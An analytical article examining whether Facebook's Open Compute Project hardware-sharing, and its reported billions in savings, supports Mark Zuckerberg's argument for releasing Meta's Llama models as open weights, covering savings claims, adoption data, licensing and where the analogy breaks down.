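# The Open Compute Project as Mark Zuckerberg's precedent for open-weight Llama

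## What is the Open Compute Project, and how did it save Facebook money?

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a nonprofit through which companies share designs for servers, racks, network switches and data centers. Facebook, now Meta, founded it in April 2011 by publishing the designs of its new data center in Prineville, Oregon. More than 500 companies belong to it today. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has since argued that giving away hardware designs saved the company billions of dollars, so giving away AI models should pay off too.

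He had in mind Llama, a family of language models that Meta released from 2023 to 2025. Llama models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Open-weight models usually come without their training data or full training code. "Open source" is an older, stricter term. It describes software or designs published with permission for anyone to use, study, change and share them. Zuckerberg also calls Llama open source, which critics dispute.

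### What Facebook published in 2011

Facebook started designing its own hardware because much of what the mass manufacturers sold did not fit its needs, according to AFP's *Facebook makes data centers greener and cheaper* (2011). A team that began with three people worked for two years in a basement electronics lab at the company's Palo Alto headquarters. Jonathan Heiliger, then vice president of technical operations, listed the main design choices in Facebook's *Building efficient data centers with the Open Compute Project* (2011). Electricity ran through the data center at 480 volts to reduce energy loss. The engineers replaced the central uninterruptible power supply, the large battery system that keeps an ordinary data center running through a power cut, with batteries in cabinets near the servers. They also removed everything from the servers that did not help efficiency, including the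 paint, logos and front panel.

On April 7, 2011, Facebook (2011) released specifications and mechanical drawings for the motherboards, power supplies, server cases, racks and battery cabinets, along with the building's electrical and mechanical plans. The company and its partners had spent tens of millions of dollars on the work. AMD, Dell, HP and Intel had helped develop the designs, and Dell and Synnex agreed to supply servers built to the specification. Goldman Sachs, Fidelity and Rackspace were among the first supporters.

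Facebook broke with industry custom by publishing its hardware designs. Google and Amazon also designed their own equipment but treated it as a trade secret, according to Business Insider India's *Facebook Saved 'Over $1 Billion' By Inventing Its Own Computers* (2014). Mitchell's *Open Compute* (2011) reports that Heiliger compared the industry to the film *Fight Club*, whose characters may not talk about the club. Zuckerberg explained in 2014 that the first company to design something may gain by keeping it secret, but that for Facebook "it was much better to collaborate with the community."

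Facebook was not the first, so it had less to lose by releasing its designs. The day after the launch, the energy researcher Koomey (2011) wrote about the release in *The importance of Facebook releasing technical details on their data center designs*. He thought other big internet companies would learn something from Prineville, but that the widest gap in efficiency was between big internet companies and the in-house data centers of ordinary businesses. On that view, Facebook was mostly giving its best ideas to firms that did not compete with it.

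### How a published design lowers prices

Open Rack, one of OCP's best-known designs, is an example of how the hardware saves money. A rack is the metal frame that holds servers in a data center. A conventional rack takes equipment 19 inches wide, and each server normally has its own power supply. Open Rack takes equipment about 21 inches wide in a cabinet of the same outer width, which leaves more room for cooling air. One shelf of power supplies converts the building's current for the whole rack and feeds it to the servers through a pair of metal bars at the back. Technicians do all their work from the front. Any company that used this rack would save money on cooling and power conversion, even if it kept the design secret.

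Publishing the designs brings further savings that depend on other companies. Any manufacturer may build the rack without paying a license fee. Manufacturers adopt a specification because they know data center operators will buy the product, as OCP's Cliff Grossner explained in The Stack's *The Open Compute Project is building a powerful head of steam*. Several manufacturers then compete for the same orders. As more operators order the same parts, each manufacturer spreads its engineering and tooling costs over more units and can charge less for each.

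Switching suppliers also gets easier, since one company's server fits into another company's rack. Sverdlik (2020), in *Open Compute Isn’t Only for Hyperscale Data Centers, Increasingly So*, describes why this appeals to telephone companies, whose traditional suppliers sold expensive boxes with parts that worked only with each other. Being able to switch puts a buyer in a stronger position to negotiate, even if it stays with its current supplier.

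Finally, other members improve the design, so Facebook gets help from engineers it didn't hire. Facebook's original power supplies delivered 12.5 volts. When Google joined in 2016, its first contribution was a way to distribute power in the rack at 48 volts, which it developed with Facebook. At nearly four times the voltage, the same power needs about a quarter of the current. Heat loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same metal bars waste roughly a fifteenth as much energy.

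### The savings claims

In its first figures, released at the launch, Facebook said its Prineville data center used 38 percent less energy than its existing facilities for the same work and cost 24 percent less to build out. AFP reported the comparison as one with the industry average, which would be a much bolder claim. Facebook's *Designing a very efficient data center* puts the cut in capital cost at 45 percent, presumably against a different baseline.

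Part of Prineville's 38 percent energy saving came from lower overhead. Power usage effectiveness is the total energy a data center draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so a value of 1 would mean no overhead. Prineville began at 1.07, while Facebook's older facilities averaged 1.5, a difference that cuts total energy by about 29 percent for the same computing load. To reach 38 percent, the servers must also have needed about 13 percent less energy for the same work. Both gains came from better engineering, and Facebook achieved them before any outsider could build from its drawings.

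In January 2014, Zuckerberg told OCP's annual summit that the project had saved Facebook more than $1.2 billion in infrastructure costs over three years, as reported in The Next Web's *Facebook says Open Compute Project helped it save $1.2B in infrastructure costs* (2014). In March 2015, Facebook's *Open Compute Project Summit* (2015) put the three-year savings at "nearly $2 billion." The two periods overlap by about two years, so adding the figures would count much of the money twice.

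The wording of the second claim matters more than the rounding, because Facebook did not credit the savings to OCP alone. It credited "OCP and related efficiency work," and DatacenterDynamics reported the savings as the effect of OCP "along with other measures." Jay Parikh, then Facebook's vice president of engineering, said the company had tracked the savings across its data centers, software and network, according to CIO's *Facebook nets billions in savings from Open Compute Project*. At Facebook's scale, code that does the same work on fewer servers saves a great deal of money, and it would do so without OCP.

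Even the hardware share of the total combines savings from custom design with savings from publishing that design. Suppose a standard server costs $100, and Facebook lowers the price to $80 by designing its own without the parts it doesn't need. It then publishes the design, other companies order the same machine, and the extra volume lowers the price to $75. Facebook can truthfully announce a saving of $25, but it would have saved $20 of that even if it had kept the design secret, so only the other $5 is evidence for openness. If the $2 billion split in the same hypothetical proportion, publication would have saved Facebook $400 million.

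Outsiders can't calculate how much of the savings came from opening the designs, because Facebook has never published what it would have paid for the same machines under a secret design. Most of the available evidence suggests the share was modest. Facebook was buying custom servers from a special division of Dell for years before OCP, according to The Next Platform's review of the project's first nine years. Facebook was also an enormous customer by itself. The Next Platform's best guess is that Facebook took about 1 million OCP servers in 2019, while all the buyers without a seat on OCP's board took about 400,000 between them. A manufacturer already gets most of the economies of scale from an order for a million machines.

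Amazon is the nearest thing to a control case, because it has hardware made to its own designs and evidently did not need to publish anything to do so. One of its suppliers is Wiwynn, a contract manufacturer (a company that builds hardware to a customer's or a published design) that also takes part in OCP. Amazon (2026) announced in September that the two companies would expand a factory in Texas for this custom equipment.

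The Next Platform, however, argues that Facebook and Microsoft "gain more than they give," because open designs helped them undermine the established server brands and buy from manufacturers that accept very thin margins. If so, Facebook lowered the price of its machines by publishing designs that weakened its suppliers' bargaining position, an effect that sales volumes do not capture. This account is plausible, but The Next Platform gives no prices to support it.

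### How far the industry followed

Zuckerberg later said that the industry standardized on Facebook's design. The membership list partly supports this. Microsoft joined in early 2014 and Google in March 2016. Darrow (2016), in *Google Climbs Aboard Open Compute Bandwagon*, called Amazon's cloud division "the one glaring Open Compute no-show." Google took a seat on the board in 2020. Chen and Chen, in *Arm, AMD, and Nvidia join OCP board as AWS remains absent*, reported that AMD, Arm and Nvidia joined the board in 2025. They also repeated an industry rumor that Amazon forbids its staff to take part, though they name Amazon among the early participants. The research firm Omdia told Sverdlik in 2020, however, that Amazon had recently begun to install some OCP equipment.

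Companies could join OCP without adopting Facebook's designs. Microsoft brought its own server designs, and The Next Platform describes the result as a fork, the software term for a project that splits into two versions. In 2015 Microsoft proposed putting batteries inside each server case, where Facebook had used separate cabinets, and said this cut the cost of backup power to a fifth. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had their own rack program in China, Project Scorpio. OCP's supporters had hoped to win over large ordinary companies early, but these mostly held back because, according to The Next Platform, "the racks were just too weird." By 2016 OCP's president, Jason Taylor of Facebook, was naming equipment for the old 19-inch rack as a coming trend. Most of the manufacturers had organized themselves to serve giant customers, and in 2020 a company that wanted only a few machines still had trouble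 ordering them.

Sales figures give a rough measure of how widely the designs were adopted. Omdia, which OCP hired to study its market, put 2019 sales to buyers not on OCP's board at $3.6 billion, or 2.25 percent of all spending on such equipment. The Next Platform added back the biggest customers, which that figure excludes, and estimated that OCP designs made up about 22 percent of servers shipped that year and 19 percent of server revenue, but warned that these estimates were very uncertain. Facebook and Microsoft together bought about 70 percent of those servers, and their designs were largely different.

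Later counts are higher, but they are hard to compare. *Open Compute Project Hardware Sales to Hit $46B by 2025* (Wong, 2021) reports Omdia's estimate that buyers outside the board spent $16.1 billion in 2020. A year earlier, Omdia had forecast $5.3 billion for 2020, so it had probably changed what it was counting. Three quarters of the 271 corporate technology buyers surveyed for the same study had tested OCP equipment, and nine in ten of those had gone on to use it in production. Omdia's Vlad Galabov concluded that OCP was creating de facto standards for data center hardware.

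Servers that follow OCP-recognized specifications probably made up between 17 and 30 percent of the server market in 2025. Open Compute Project's *OCP Adoption* (2025) describes a study by the research firm IDC that put that year's spending on OCP-recognized equipment at $132 billion. IDC valued the whole server market at $444 billion, according to BizTechReports' *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (2026). The first figure is 30 percent of the second, but that is too high for servers because the $132 billion also covers storage, switches, cooling and power equipment. IDC also forecast that spending on OCP servers alone would grow 35.7 percent a year to $258.9 billion in 2029, which implies about $76 billion in 2025, or 17 percent of the market. That is probably too low, because it would mean that spending on other OCP equipment shrinks by 2029, while IDC expects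 cooling, power and racks to grow fast.

Facebook's practice of buying servers directly from contract manufacturers has spread further than OCP designs have. These direct sales, which include OCP machines but also secret designs like Amazon's, made up about 23 percent of server revenue in 2019. By the last quarter of 2025 their share had reached 53.2 percent, according to the IDC figures in Seminara and Fernandez (2026). The largest buyers now mostly buy servers this way, but they differ in whose designs they use and whether they publish them.

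OCP's influence is easier to see in the AI data centers of 2025 and 2026, where racks draw too much power for the old equipment. Open Compute Project's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision* (2025) presents a power cabinet that Google, Meta and Microsoft specified together. The cabinet stands beside the servers and supplies them at 400 or 800 volts, enough for racks that draw 100 kilowatts to 1 megawatt. The three companies chose 400 volts as the nominal level partly because electric-car makers already buy such components in bulk, so the volume argument applies here too. Google contributed a liquid-cooling unit for about 2 megawatts of heat, which any supplier may build and improve. Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) adds a wider version of Open Rack for AI equipment.

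Chip companies now bring designs to the project too. At the October 2026 summit, which reportedly drew a record 15,000 people, server makers showed racks full of Intel processors, many built to the third version of Open Rack, and AMD presented a rack blueprint based on an OCP specification (Martin, 2026, *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*). Nvidia contributed the rack and server trays for its Vera Rubin generation of AI systems (Mitchell, 2026, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*). Competitors may copy the metalwork, power bars and cooling connections, but the chips remain proprietary. The newest version of Nvidia's rack specification also accepts 19-inch equipment, the format Facebook designed Open Rack to replace.

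## How did Zuckerberg argue from Open Compute to Llama?

Zuckerberg argued that an AI model is much like a server design for Meta, because the company uses it on an enormous scale but doesn't sell it. He reasoned that publishing models should make AI cheaper, as publishing server designs had done for servers. He first drew the parallel on an earnings call in April 2023 and added figures in a podcast interview a year later. In July 2024 he used it again in an essay to support a broader case.

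### The first version, in April 2023

When Meta held its earnings call on April 26, 2023, it had offered the first Llama model only to researchers. An analyst asked what the company might do to make AI more open than the mobile internet. Zuckerberg answered that Meta keeps the code for its main products to itself but has often given away the infrastructure underneath, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). His first example was Open Compute.

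His reason was commercial. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing through cloud services, so they have an incentive to keep good infrastructure private. Meta sold no cloud service, so it stood to gain more if other companies adopted its tools, improved them and, as with Open Compute, drove down their cost. Zuckerberg extended this argument to AI models at the end of the same answer, saying he expected Meta to help build an open ecosystem for "the basic models." Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Meta Open Sources Another AI Model*, took the remarks to be about cloud software and made the extension to AI models himself.

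Later in the call he relied more on the example of PyTorch, Meta's free software library for building AI models. Much of the industry uses PyTorch, so when an outside developer invents something with it, Meta's engineers can adopt it with little work. Zuckerberg then named Open Compute as another project that had brought Meta new ideas and lower costs. PyTorch gives reason to hope that outsiders will improve Llama, and Open Compute that wide adoption will make it cheaper.

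Three months later Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. On the July earnings call (Meta, 2023), Zuckerberg had an example of outsiders cutting costs. Developers had applied quantization to the first Llama, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model needed less memory and ran on cheaper machines. He said Meta was spending so much on AI equipment that this kind of help could turn into "quite a big savings." In February, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), he described Llama itself as "general infrastructure." On both calls he also said that popular open projects help Meta recruit.

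### The $10 billion model

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast episode released on April 18, 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, assuming it was safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. When Patel pressed him on the cost, Zuckerberg brought up Open Compute as probably the biggest open project in Meta's history. He said that because the industry had standardized on Meta's design, prices fell for everyone and Meta saved billions.

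He then estimated what Meta could save on AI. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars over time, perhaps $100 billion or more. If outsiders worked out how to run the models 10 percent more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions. A 10 percent saving on $100 billion is $10 billion, the full price of Patel's hypothetical model, but on $30 billion it is only $3 billion.

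The saving should be compared with what Meta gives up by releasing the weights, not with the price of the model, and this comparison is more favorable to Zuckerberg. Meta would train the model for its own apps anyway, so it spends the $10 billion whether or not it releases the weights. By releasing them, it loses only what it could have earned by keeping them private, either from customers paying for access or from products that rivals couldn't match.

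Partway through his answer, Zuckerberg also changed his explanation of how openness saves money. In his account, servers got cheaper because manufacturers made more of the same machine. Nobody manufactures copies of Llama, so most of the savings have to come from better ways of running it. On the October 2024 earnings call (Meta, 2024), Zuckerberg said that Nvidia and AMD were tuning their chips to run Llama well as more people adopted it. This is the closest parallel to Open Compute, where manufacturers built for Open Rack. He gave no figure for what the chip tuning saved Meta. He raised his example of an efficiency gain to 20 percent, but that number was also hypothetical.

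### The July 2024 essay

Zuckerberg's fullest written case, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), came out on July 23 with the Llama 3.1 models. It opens with Linux, the free operating system. Big technology companies once spent heavily on their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system. Linux first attracted developers because it was cheaper and they could change its code. It later became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions, and it now underlies most cloud computing and most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way.

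Open Compute comes much later, as the last of Zuckerberg's four reasons for not worrying about giving up a technical advantage. He first argued that Llama needs many outside users for good tools and chips to develop around it, that competition is so close that a release gives away little, and that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models. He then cited the billions of dollars Meta saved through Open Compute, along with PyTorch and other free software, as proof that the approach had worked before.

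Linux is good evidence that an open system can overtake closed ones. But it isn't evidence that releasing a system pays off for the company that built it, because Linus Torvalds started Linux as a student and no company had spent billions on it before giving it away. Open Compute can provide that evidence, at least in principle, because Facebook paid for the original designs and reported savings far larger than their cost. It is weaker evidence than Linux that an open model can catch up with closed ones and keep up with them.

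A week after the essay, Zuckerberg spoke at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. According to The Next Platform's *For Meta Platforms, An Open AI Policy Is The Best Policy* (2024), he said that Meta had published its data center designs partly because of its late start, and that its good experience with such projects had left it inclined to release Llama.

### The argument step by step

Put together, Zuckerberg's statements amount to an argument with five premises:

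1. A model is infrastructure. Meta's products are the apps and assistants it builds on the model, and those stay closed.
2. If Meta releases the weights, outsiders will make the model cheaper to run or better.
3. Meta is a huge user of its own models, so even a small improvement is worth a lot to it.
4. Rivals have models of similar quality, so Meta gives away little advantage.
5. Meta doesn't sell access to its models, so it gives up little revenue.

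Open Compute mainly supports the claims that outsiders will lower costs and that a huge user will gain from those lower costs. Meta is clearly such a user. Zuckerberg told Patel that it probably needs much more computing for inference, relative to training, than most other AI developers, because it serves so many people. The remaining premises are about the AI market and could stop being true even if everything Zuckerberg said about servers remained correct.

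Two of the premises are also in tension. If Meta's model is far ahead, releasing it gives rivals a real advantage, but if it is far behind, outside developers will work on someone else's model and Meta will get few improvements. The argument therefore works best for a model near the front with close competitors. Zuckerberg seems to have recognized this, because he wrote that Llama could become the standard by being "consistently competitive, efficient, and open generation after generation." The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted that passage, agreed that a release gave away little while the race was so close, but expected the race to slow eventually.

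### When release pays

Zuckerberg's arithmetic fits a simple condition. Over a given period, releasing a model pays if:

saving rate × total spending > revenue given up + advantage given up

The saving rate is the share of Meta's AI spending that the release saves. The advantage given up is the profit Meta loses when rivals use its model to compete with it. Outsiders don't know either value, so the table uses invented figures for everything except the podcast's 10 percent and $100 billion. Each row after the first changes one number.

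| Case | Saving rate | Spending | Revenue given up | Advantage given up | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | +$6 billion |
| Outsiders help less | 2% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | −$2 billion |
| Meta spends less | 10% | $30 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Meta could have sold access | 10% | $100 billion | $8 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
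| Rivals gain more | 10% | $100 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion | −$3 billion |

In the starting case, Meta saves 10 percent and needs only 4 percent to break even. But the rate should include only savings that Meta would have missed without the release. Researchers also improve other companies' open models, and Meta can copy any technique they publish. If 7 of the 10 percentage points would have reached Meta that way, only 3 count, and Meta loses $1 billion. Zuckerberg answered on the October 2024 call that researchers who work on Llama publish results that already fit Meta's systems, so Meta can adopt them easily.

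Meta's spending has grown a great deal since the podcast, which helps Zuckerberg's case. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 3Q'24 Update* (2024) puts the company's guidance for 2024 capital spending at $38 billion to $40 billion. For 2026, Meta has raised the low end of its range to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026). Outsiders would have had to save Meta about 10 percent of the 2024 total to cover the table's $4 billion of costs, but only 3 percent of the 2026 total.

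Those percentages are too favorable, because capital spending also pays for buildings and for the computers that choose which posts and ads people see. Zuckerberg told Patel that much of Meta's computing went to these recommendation systems. Giving a model away probably also costs more now. Companies spend more on AI partly because they expect better models to earn more, and a company that gives its model away forgoes some of those earnings.

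In 2023 and 2024, Meta expected little revenue from Llama. Its license required the largest cloud companies to make a deal before reselling the model, and Zuckerberg wanted a share of what they earned. He didn't expect much in the near term, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July 2023 that Llama would not produce a separate line of business revenue. That forecast was for a model Meta had already decided to give away, so it doesn't show how much a closed Llama could have earned.

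### The limits Zuckerberg set

Zuckerberg never promised to release every model. His condition, "as long as it's helping us," made each release depend on Meta's interests at the time, and he told Patel that the company would have to keep evaluating the question. He had also reserved the right to stop on safety grounds, as MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update* (2023) recorded the year before. These conditions mattered later, when Meta kept some of its models closed.

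Zuckerberg was most specific about the premise that a model is infrastructure. If the model became "more of the product itself," he told Patel, deciding whether to release it openly would be "a trickier economic calculation," because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. Meta would then be giving up more revenue and more advantage. He didn't think AI had reached that point.

Other remarks in the same interview suggest that it was getting closer. For Llama 2, Meta's engineers had to write special code so that Meta's assistant could use tools such as Google search. Llama 3 could do much of this without the extra code, and Meta planned to build more such abilities into Llama 4. With each generation, Meta moved work from its closed product into the model it gave away. Zuckerberg also said that if another company made good advances in reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot,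 Meta's product would be "lame" by comparison.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim two months earlier that releasing models takes little away from what makes Meta's products different. He could still point to the unique data and product integrations he mentioned on that February call, and to apps that more than 3 billion people use every day. A rival would not get any of these from the weights. But they protect Meta much less against a company like Google, which has billions of users of its own, than against small competitors.

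### Staying independent of Apple and Google

Meta also built Llama to avoid depending on other companies' models, a reason that has little to do with lower costs. Zuckerberg complained to Patel that Apple and Google act as gatekeepers on phones because they take a share of app makers' revenue and, worse in his view, can block features outright. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over AI products, and he thought it worth building a model just to prevent that. He had used similar reasoning in July 2023 to defend Meta's heavy losses on headsets and glasses.

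On its own, this argument justifies building a model but not releasing it, since a secret model would also free Meta from depending on a competitor. To justify releasing the model, Zuckerberg argued in the essay that a Llama used only by Meta would lack the tools and specially tuned chips that develop around a popular system, and would end up like the closed versions of Unix. Meta would be independent but have an inferior model. At SIGGRAPH, he said that Llama "almost wouldn't even work that well" if Meta didn't open it.

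Open Compute doesn't illustrate the gatekeeper problem, because Facebook could buy servers from several manufacturers in 2011 and none of them could stop it from launching a feature.

Zuckerberg has since extended the argument about control beyond Meta's own position. In August 2026 he published another long essay in favor of open source, which Chan (2026) describes in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. In the essay, he warned that a few companies, institutions or governments could end up controlling the most advanced AI, and argued for distributing it broadly to individuals.

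## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it break down?

In a May 2023 Stratechery update, the analyst Ben Thompson accepted Zuckerberg's Open Compute logic and took it further. He described Meta's apps as a canvas that users fill with content. If free models made content cheap to create, people would create more of it and post much of it on Facebook and Instagram. On this reasoning, Meta needed models to be plentiful, even if its own wasn't the best.

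This argument differs from Zuckerberg's but is compatible with it. Zuckerberg expected a release to lower Meta's computing bill. Thompson's argument would hold even if outsiders never saved Meta money, because Meta would gain from having more content to show. Open Compute is weak evidence for Thompson's argument, since cheaper racks didn't give Facebook's users more to post.

Both arguments follow a pattern that the programmer Joel Spolsky described in 2002. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, such as gasoline for a car, and when its price falls, demand for the other product rises. Spolsky wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," meaning that they encourage so many interchangeable suppliers that the price falls close to cost. In his examples, which the essay *Laws of Tech* quotes at length, IBM documented how the parts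 of its personal computer fitted together, so other companies made cheap memory cards and printers for it. Microsoft then licensed its operating system to IBM's imitators too, which made the computers a commodity, at IBM's expense.

Thompson also saw problems. Meta had released four AI systems in a few months under four different licenses, some of which barred commercial use. He thought this showed that Meta saw an opportunity in open source but didn't yet know how to use it. He expected Apple to gain most from open models, because it could run them on the chips in its own devices. That could still help Meta if people posted the results in its apps. Meta has since partnered with Apple to let people run one of its open models locally, according to Stratechery. Amazon, by contrast, could rent out Meta's models to cloud customers, which would benefit Meta less and might support its future competitors.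 Thompson suggested a license that would stop the big cloud companies from doing this, and two months later Llama 2 came with a restriction on the largest companies.

In April 2025 Thompson put the comparison to Zuckerberg in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. He said that hardware makers had built to Meta's designs and Meta had kept the savings, and asked how Meta would benefit economically from opening Llama. Zuckerberg replied that Meta built the model because its own services needed it, and decided afterwards to release it. He then talked at length about ads, feeds, business messaging and Meta's assistant, all of which a closed model could improve just as well. He returned only later to the reason that most resembles Open Compute, that Nvidia tunes its products for Llama as more developers use it.

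### A model can become the product

Spolsky's advice works only for a company that can tell its own product from the complement. Sun Microsystems sold computers, but it promoted Java, a programming language designed to run on any company's computers. Spolsky mocked Sun for this because it was helping to make its own product a commodity.

Facebook ran no such risk in 2011, because a rival that built the same rack would still have none of Facebook's users. The newsletter Interconnected calls Open Compute "open source as defense," because the project weakened equipment vendors' hold over Facebook. The newsletter adds that the plan would have backfired if Facebook had later sold cloud services. Facebook did consider that business. In 2013 it bought Parse, which ran the back end of other people's apps, but closed the service in 2017.

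A model is harder to classify as infrastructure than a server is. When a model helps choose the next video in a feed, the user never deals with it directly, so it is infrastructure in much the same sense as the server it runs on. But when someone asks Meta AI, the company's assistant, for advice before a hard conversation with their boss, the model's answer is most of what they want. Zuckerberg told Thompson that about a billion people used the assistant each month and that he expected some of them to pay for subscriptions eventually.

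Siegler, in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*, thought the Open Compute savings were a much better reason to release Llama than the closeness of the AI race. But he complained that Zuckerberg had never explained how Meta would make money from AI, and suspected that Zuckerberg didn't know yet. Without that explanation, investors couldn't tell whether Meta was giving away a complement or a future product. In mid-2025, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* that time spent with a chatbot is time away from the feeds where Meta earns its money. Zuckerberg's frantic hiring of AI researchers suggested to Thompson that the threat to Meta's core business was bigger than he had thought.

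Zuckerberg's best reply is that Meta's apps and data don't come with the weights, and people use Meta AI mostly inside WhatsApp. He also had a good reason for not selling access to Llama on a large scale. Meta had a limited number of AI chips, and it earned more from an extra chip by improving recommendations or ads than by serving outside developers. Thompson had defended Meta's lack of a paid service on the same grounds. If Meta didn't want those customers, it lost little revenue by giving the weights away.

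That reply is weaker now. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta charges by the token (a word or piece of a word) for Muse Spark 1.1, an update of the model behind its assistant. TheSequence lists a cloud among the businesses Meta is building, and entering that business would have made Open Compute backfire.

### Copies of a model cost almost nothing

Every new customer for a server helps pay for the tooling. A manufacturer that spends $10 million on tooling adds $100 to the cost of each server if it sells 100,000 of them, but only $10 if it sells a million.

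Making another copy of Llama takes only a download, and the people who download it don't help pay for the training. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open release, estimated in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem* that Llama 3 probably cost somewhat more than $100 million.

That leaves savings on inference, where Meta gains only from improvements it can use itself. Lambert found hosting companies charging between $3 and $9 per million input tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 model, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-4o. Those hosts compete for customers much as contract manufacturers do, but their price cuts don't lower the cost of running Llama in Meta's own data centers.

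The comparison works better for chip tuning, as Zuckerberg suggested, and Meta can benefit even when chip companies tune for another model. Zuckerberg told Patel that companies around the world had taken the architecture of Llama 2, the arrangement of its layers, and trained new models with it. Chips and software tuned for those models should run Meta's faster too. Meta could have gained some of this benefit by publishing the architecture and keeping the weights private, but engineers need real weights to measure how much a shortcut such as quantization reduces accuracy.

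When Meta released a small open model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, it named AMD, Arm, Dell, Intel and Nvidia as optimization partners, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). The model comes with a small helper that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. With the helper, Meta measured text generation up to 3.1 times as fast on one Nvidia graphics card. This gain is far bigger than the 10 percent in Zuckerberg's example, but Meta measured it on personal computers, and most of its inference spending is in data centers.

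How much tuning Meta gets from chip companies also depends on how many other models they support. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, doubted in July 2024 that Linux was a good analogy for Llama. He preferred a comparison to programming languages, where dozens of open systems coexist and none has won. If AI models develop that way, chip companies will divide their effort among them, and the more the models differ, the less of that work will help Meta. Gruber still thought openness made sense, because if no company can hold a lasting lead in language models, there is little reason to bet on a proprietary one.

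### Improvements don't flow back into the weights

When Google brought its 48-volt power system to Open Compute, Facebook didn't have to redesign its whole data center to benefit. A rack has separate parts, so one company can improve the power supply while another works on the cooling. Language models are harder to improve part by part. A company that trains its copy of Llama to read contracts changes many weights at once, and Meta has no reliable way to add that skill to the original without affecting its other abilities. Engineers can sometimes merge two modified copies, but merging copies of Llama 2 doesn't produce a new generation of the model like Llama 3.

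Lambert described a "fundamental mismatch" between language models and operating systems. Many people can build an operating system through small contributions, but a language model needs one organization to develop it centrally, and new versions come out more slowly. Zuckerberg similarly told Patel that outsiders could improve a released model up to a point. A new generation from Meta, he said, was "a big step function," and no other open model at the time matched it.

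Outsiders can send knowledge back to Meta through the research they publish, and they can build things that Meta has no time for. In April 2024 Zuckerberg wanted a model with 1 billion or 2 billion weights, or even 500 million, for simple jobs such as working out what a user is asking before a larger model answers. Meta's chips were fully occupied with training a model with 405 billion weights, so he hoped the community might make the small ones. A year later he told Thompson that Meta designed Llama for its own products first and wouldn't provide everything developers wanted. Others could fill those gaps, as they had written drivers and other additions for Linux.

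But people who build on Llama don't have to share the results, and Lambert expected most companies that build on open models to keep their versions private. Those that do publish must keep Meta's license and start the new model's name with "Llama". The Llama 3 license also banned using Llama's output to train any other family of models. Llama 3.1 lifted that ban but extended the naming rule to models trained this way. Lambert saw this as an attempt to absorb the community's work into the Llama brand. The license thus does more to get Meta credit for outside work than to give it access to that work.

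### Meta trains Llama alone and writes its license

A company that dislikes Facebook's server design can contribute its own to OCP, as Microsoft did, and a foundation with many members maintains the specifications. With Llama, however, Meta alone decides when to train a new model, what to train it on and who may use it.

Meta's license for Llama 3.1 excludes any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, unless Meta grants it separate permission. The rule affects only a few very large companies. A startup that passes 700 million later keeps its rights to that version, though it may need permission for the next one. An acceptable-use policy forbids certain uses, and companies lose the license if they sue Meta claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property.

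These restrictions are partly why critics object when Zuckerberg calls Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, which looks after the term, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024 that clearly excludes Llama, according to Fortune (2024). Llama also fails the Linux Foundation's definition, which requires information about the training data and permission for anyone to reuse and improve the model. Lambert considered the license closer to that of freeware, which costs nothing but stays under its owner's control.

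A sole owner can also tighten the terms once other companies rely on them. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, opened the game's core rules in 2000, and other publishers built products on them. In 2022, when the game was more popular than ever, Wizards tried to impose a new license. *Laws of Tech* recounts that the company backed down after a coalition of publishers prepared to abandon its rules and defend the old license in court.

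Llama's users have some protection against this, because they can keep running the copy they have. A closed provider, as Zuckerberg pointed out to Thompson, can change its service overnight and break a customer's app. Llama's users depend on Meta mainly for the next version. Meta can also choose a better license, as it did for Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0, a standard license that allows almost any use.

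The lack of a shared organization also caused quality problems. Developers complained that they couldn't tell which hosting companies had quantized Llama 3 or taken other shortcuts. When Llama 4 came out, some hosts had software bugs, and Zuckerberg partly blamed them for the model's poor first impression. Meta responded by offering its own paid access to Llama at roughly cost, so developers could see how the model was supposed to behave.

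Sole control also left Meta with the whole training bill, which it tried to share. Gruber (2025) quotes a report by The Information that Meta had spent the past year asking Microsoft, Amazon and others to contribute. Meta also raised the idea with Databricks, IBM, Oracle and at least one Middle Eastern investor. It called the plan the Llama Consortium and mainly wanted money, though it would also accept servers. In return, it discussed promoting its partners' services, perhaps by sending an executive to speak at their conferences, or telling them more about how it trained the model. Gruber compared the offer to asking for sacks of cash to throw on a bonfire. GuruFocus' *Meta Platforms (META) Seeks Partnerships for AI Model Llama Training Costs* reports that Meta also offered partners a say in Llama's features, but some hesitated to fund a model that everyone else would get for free.

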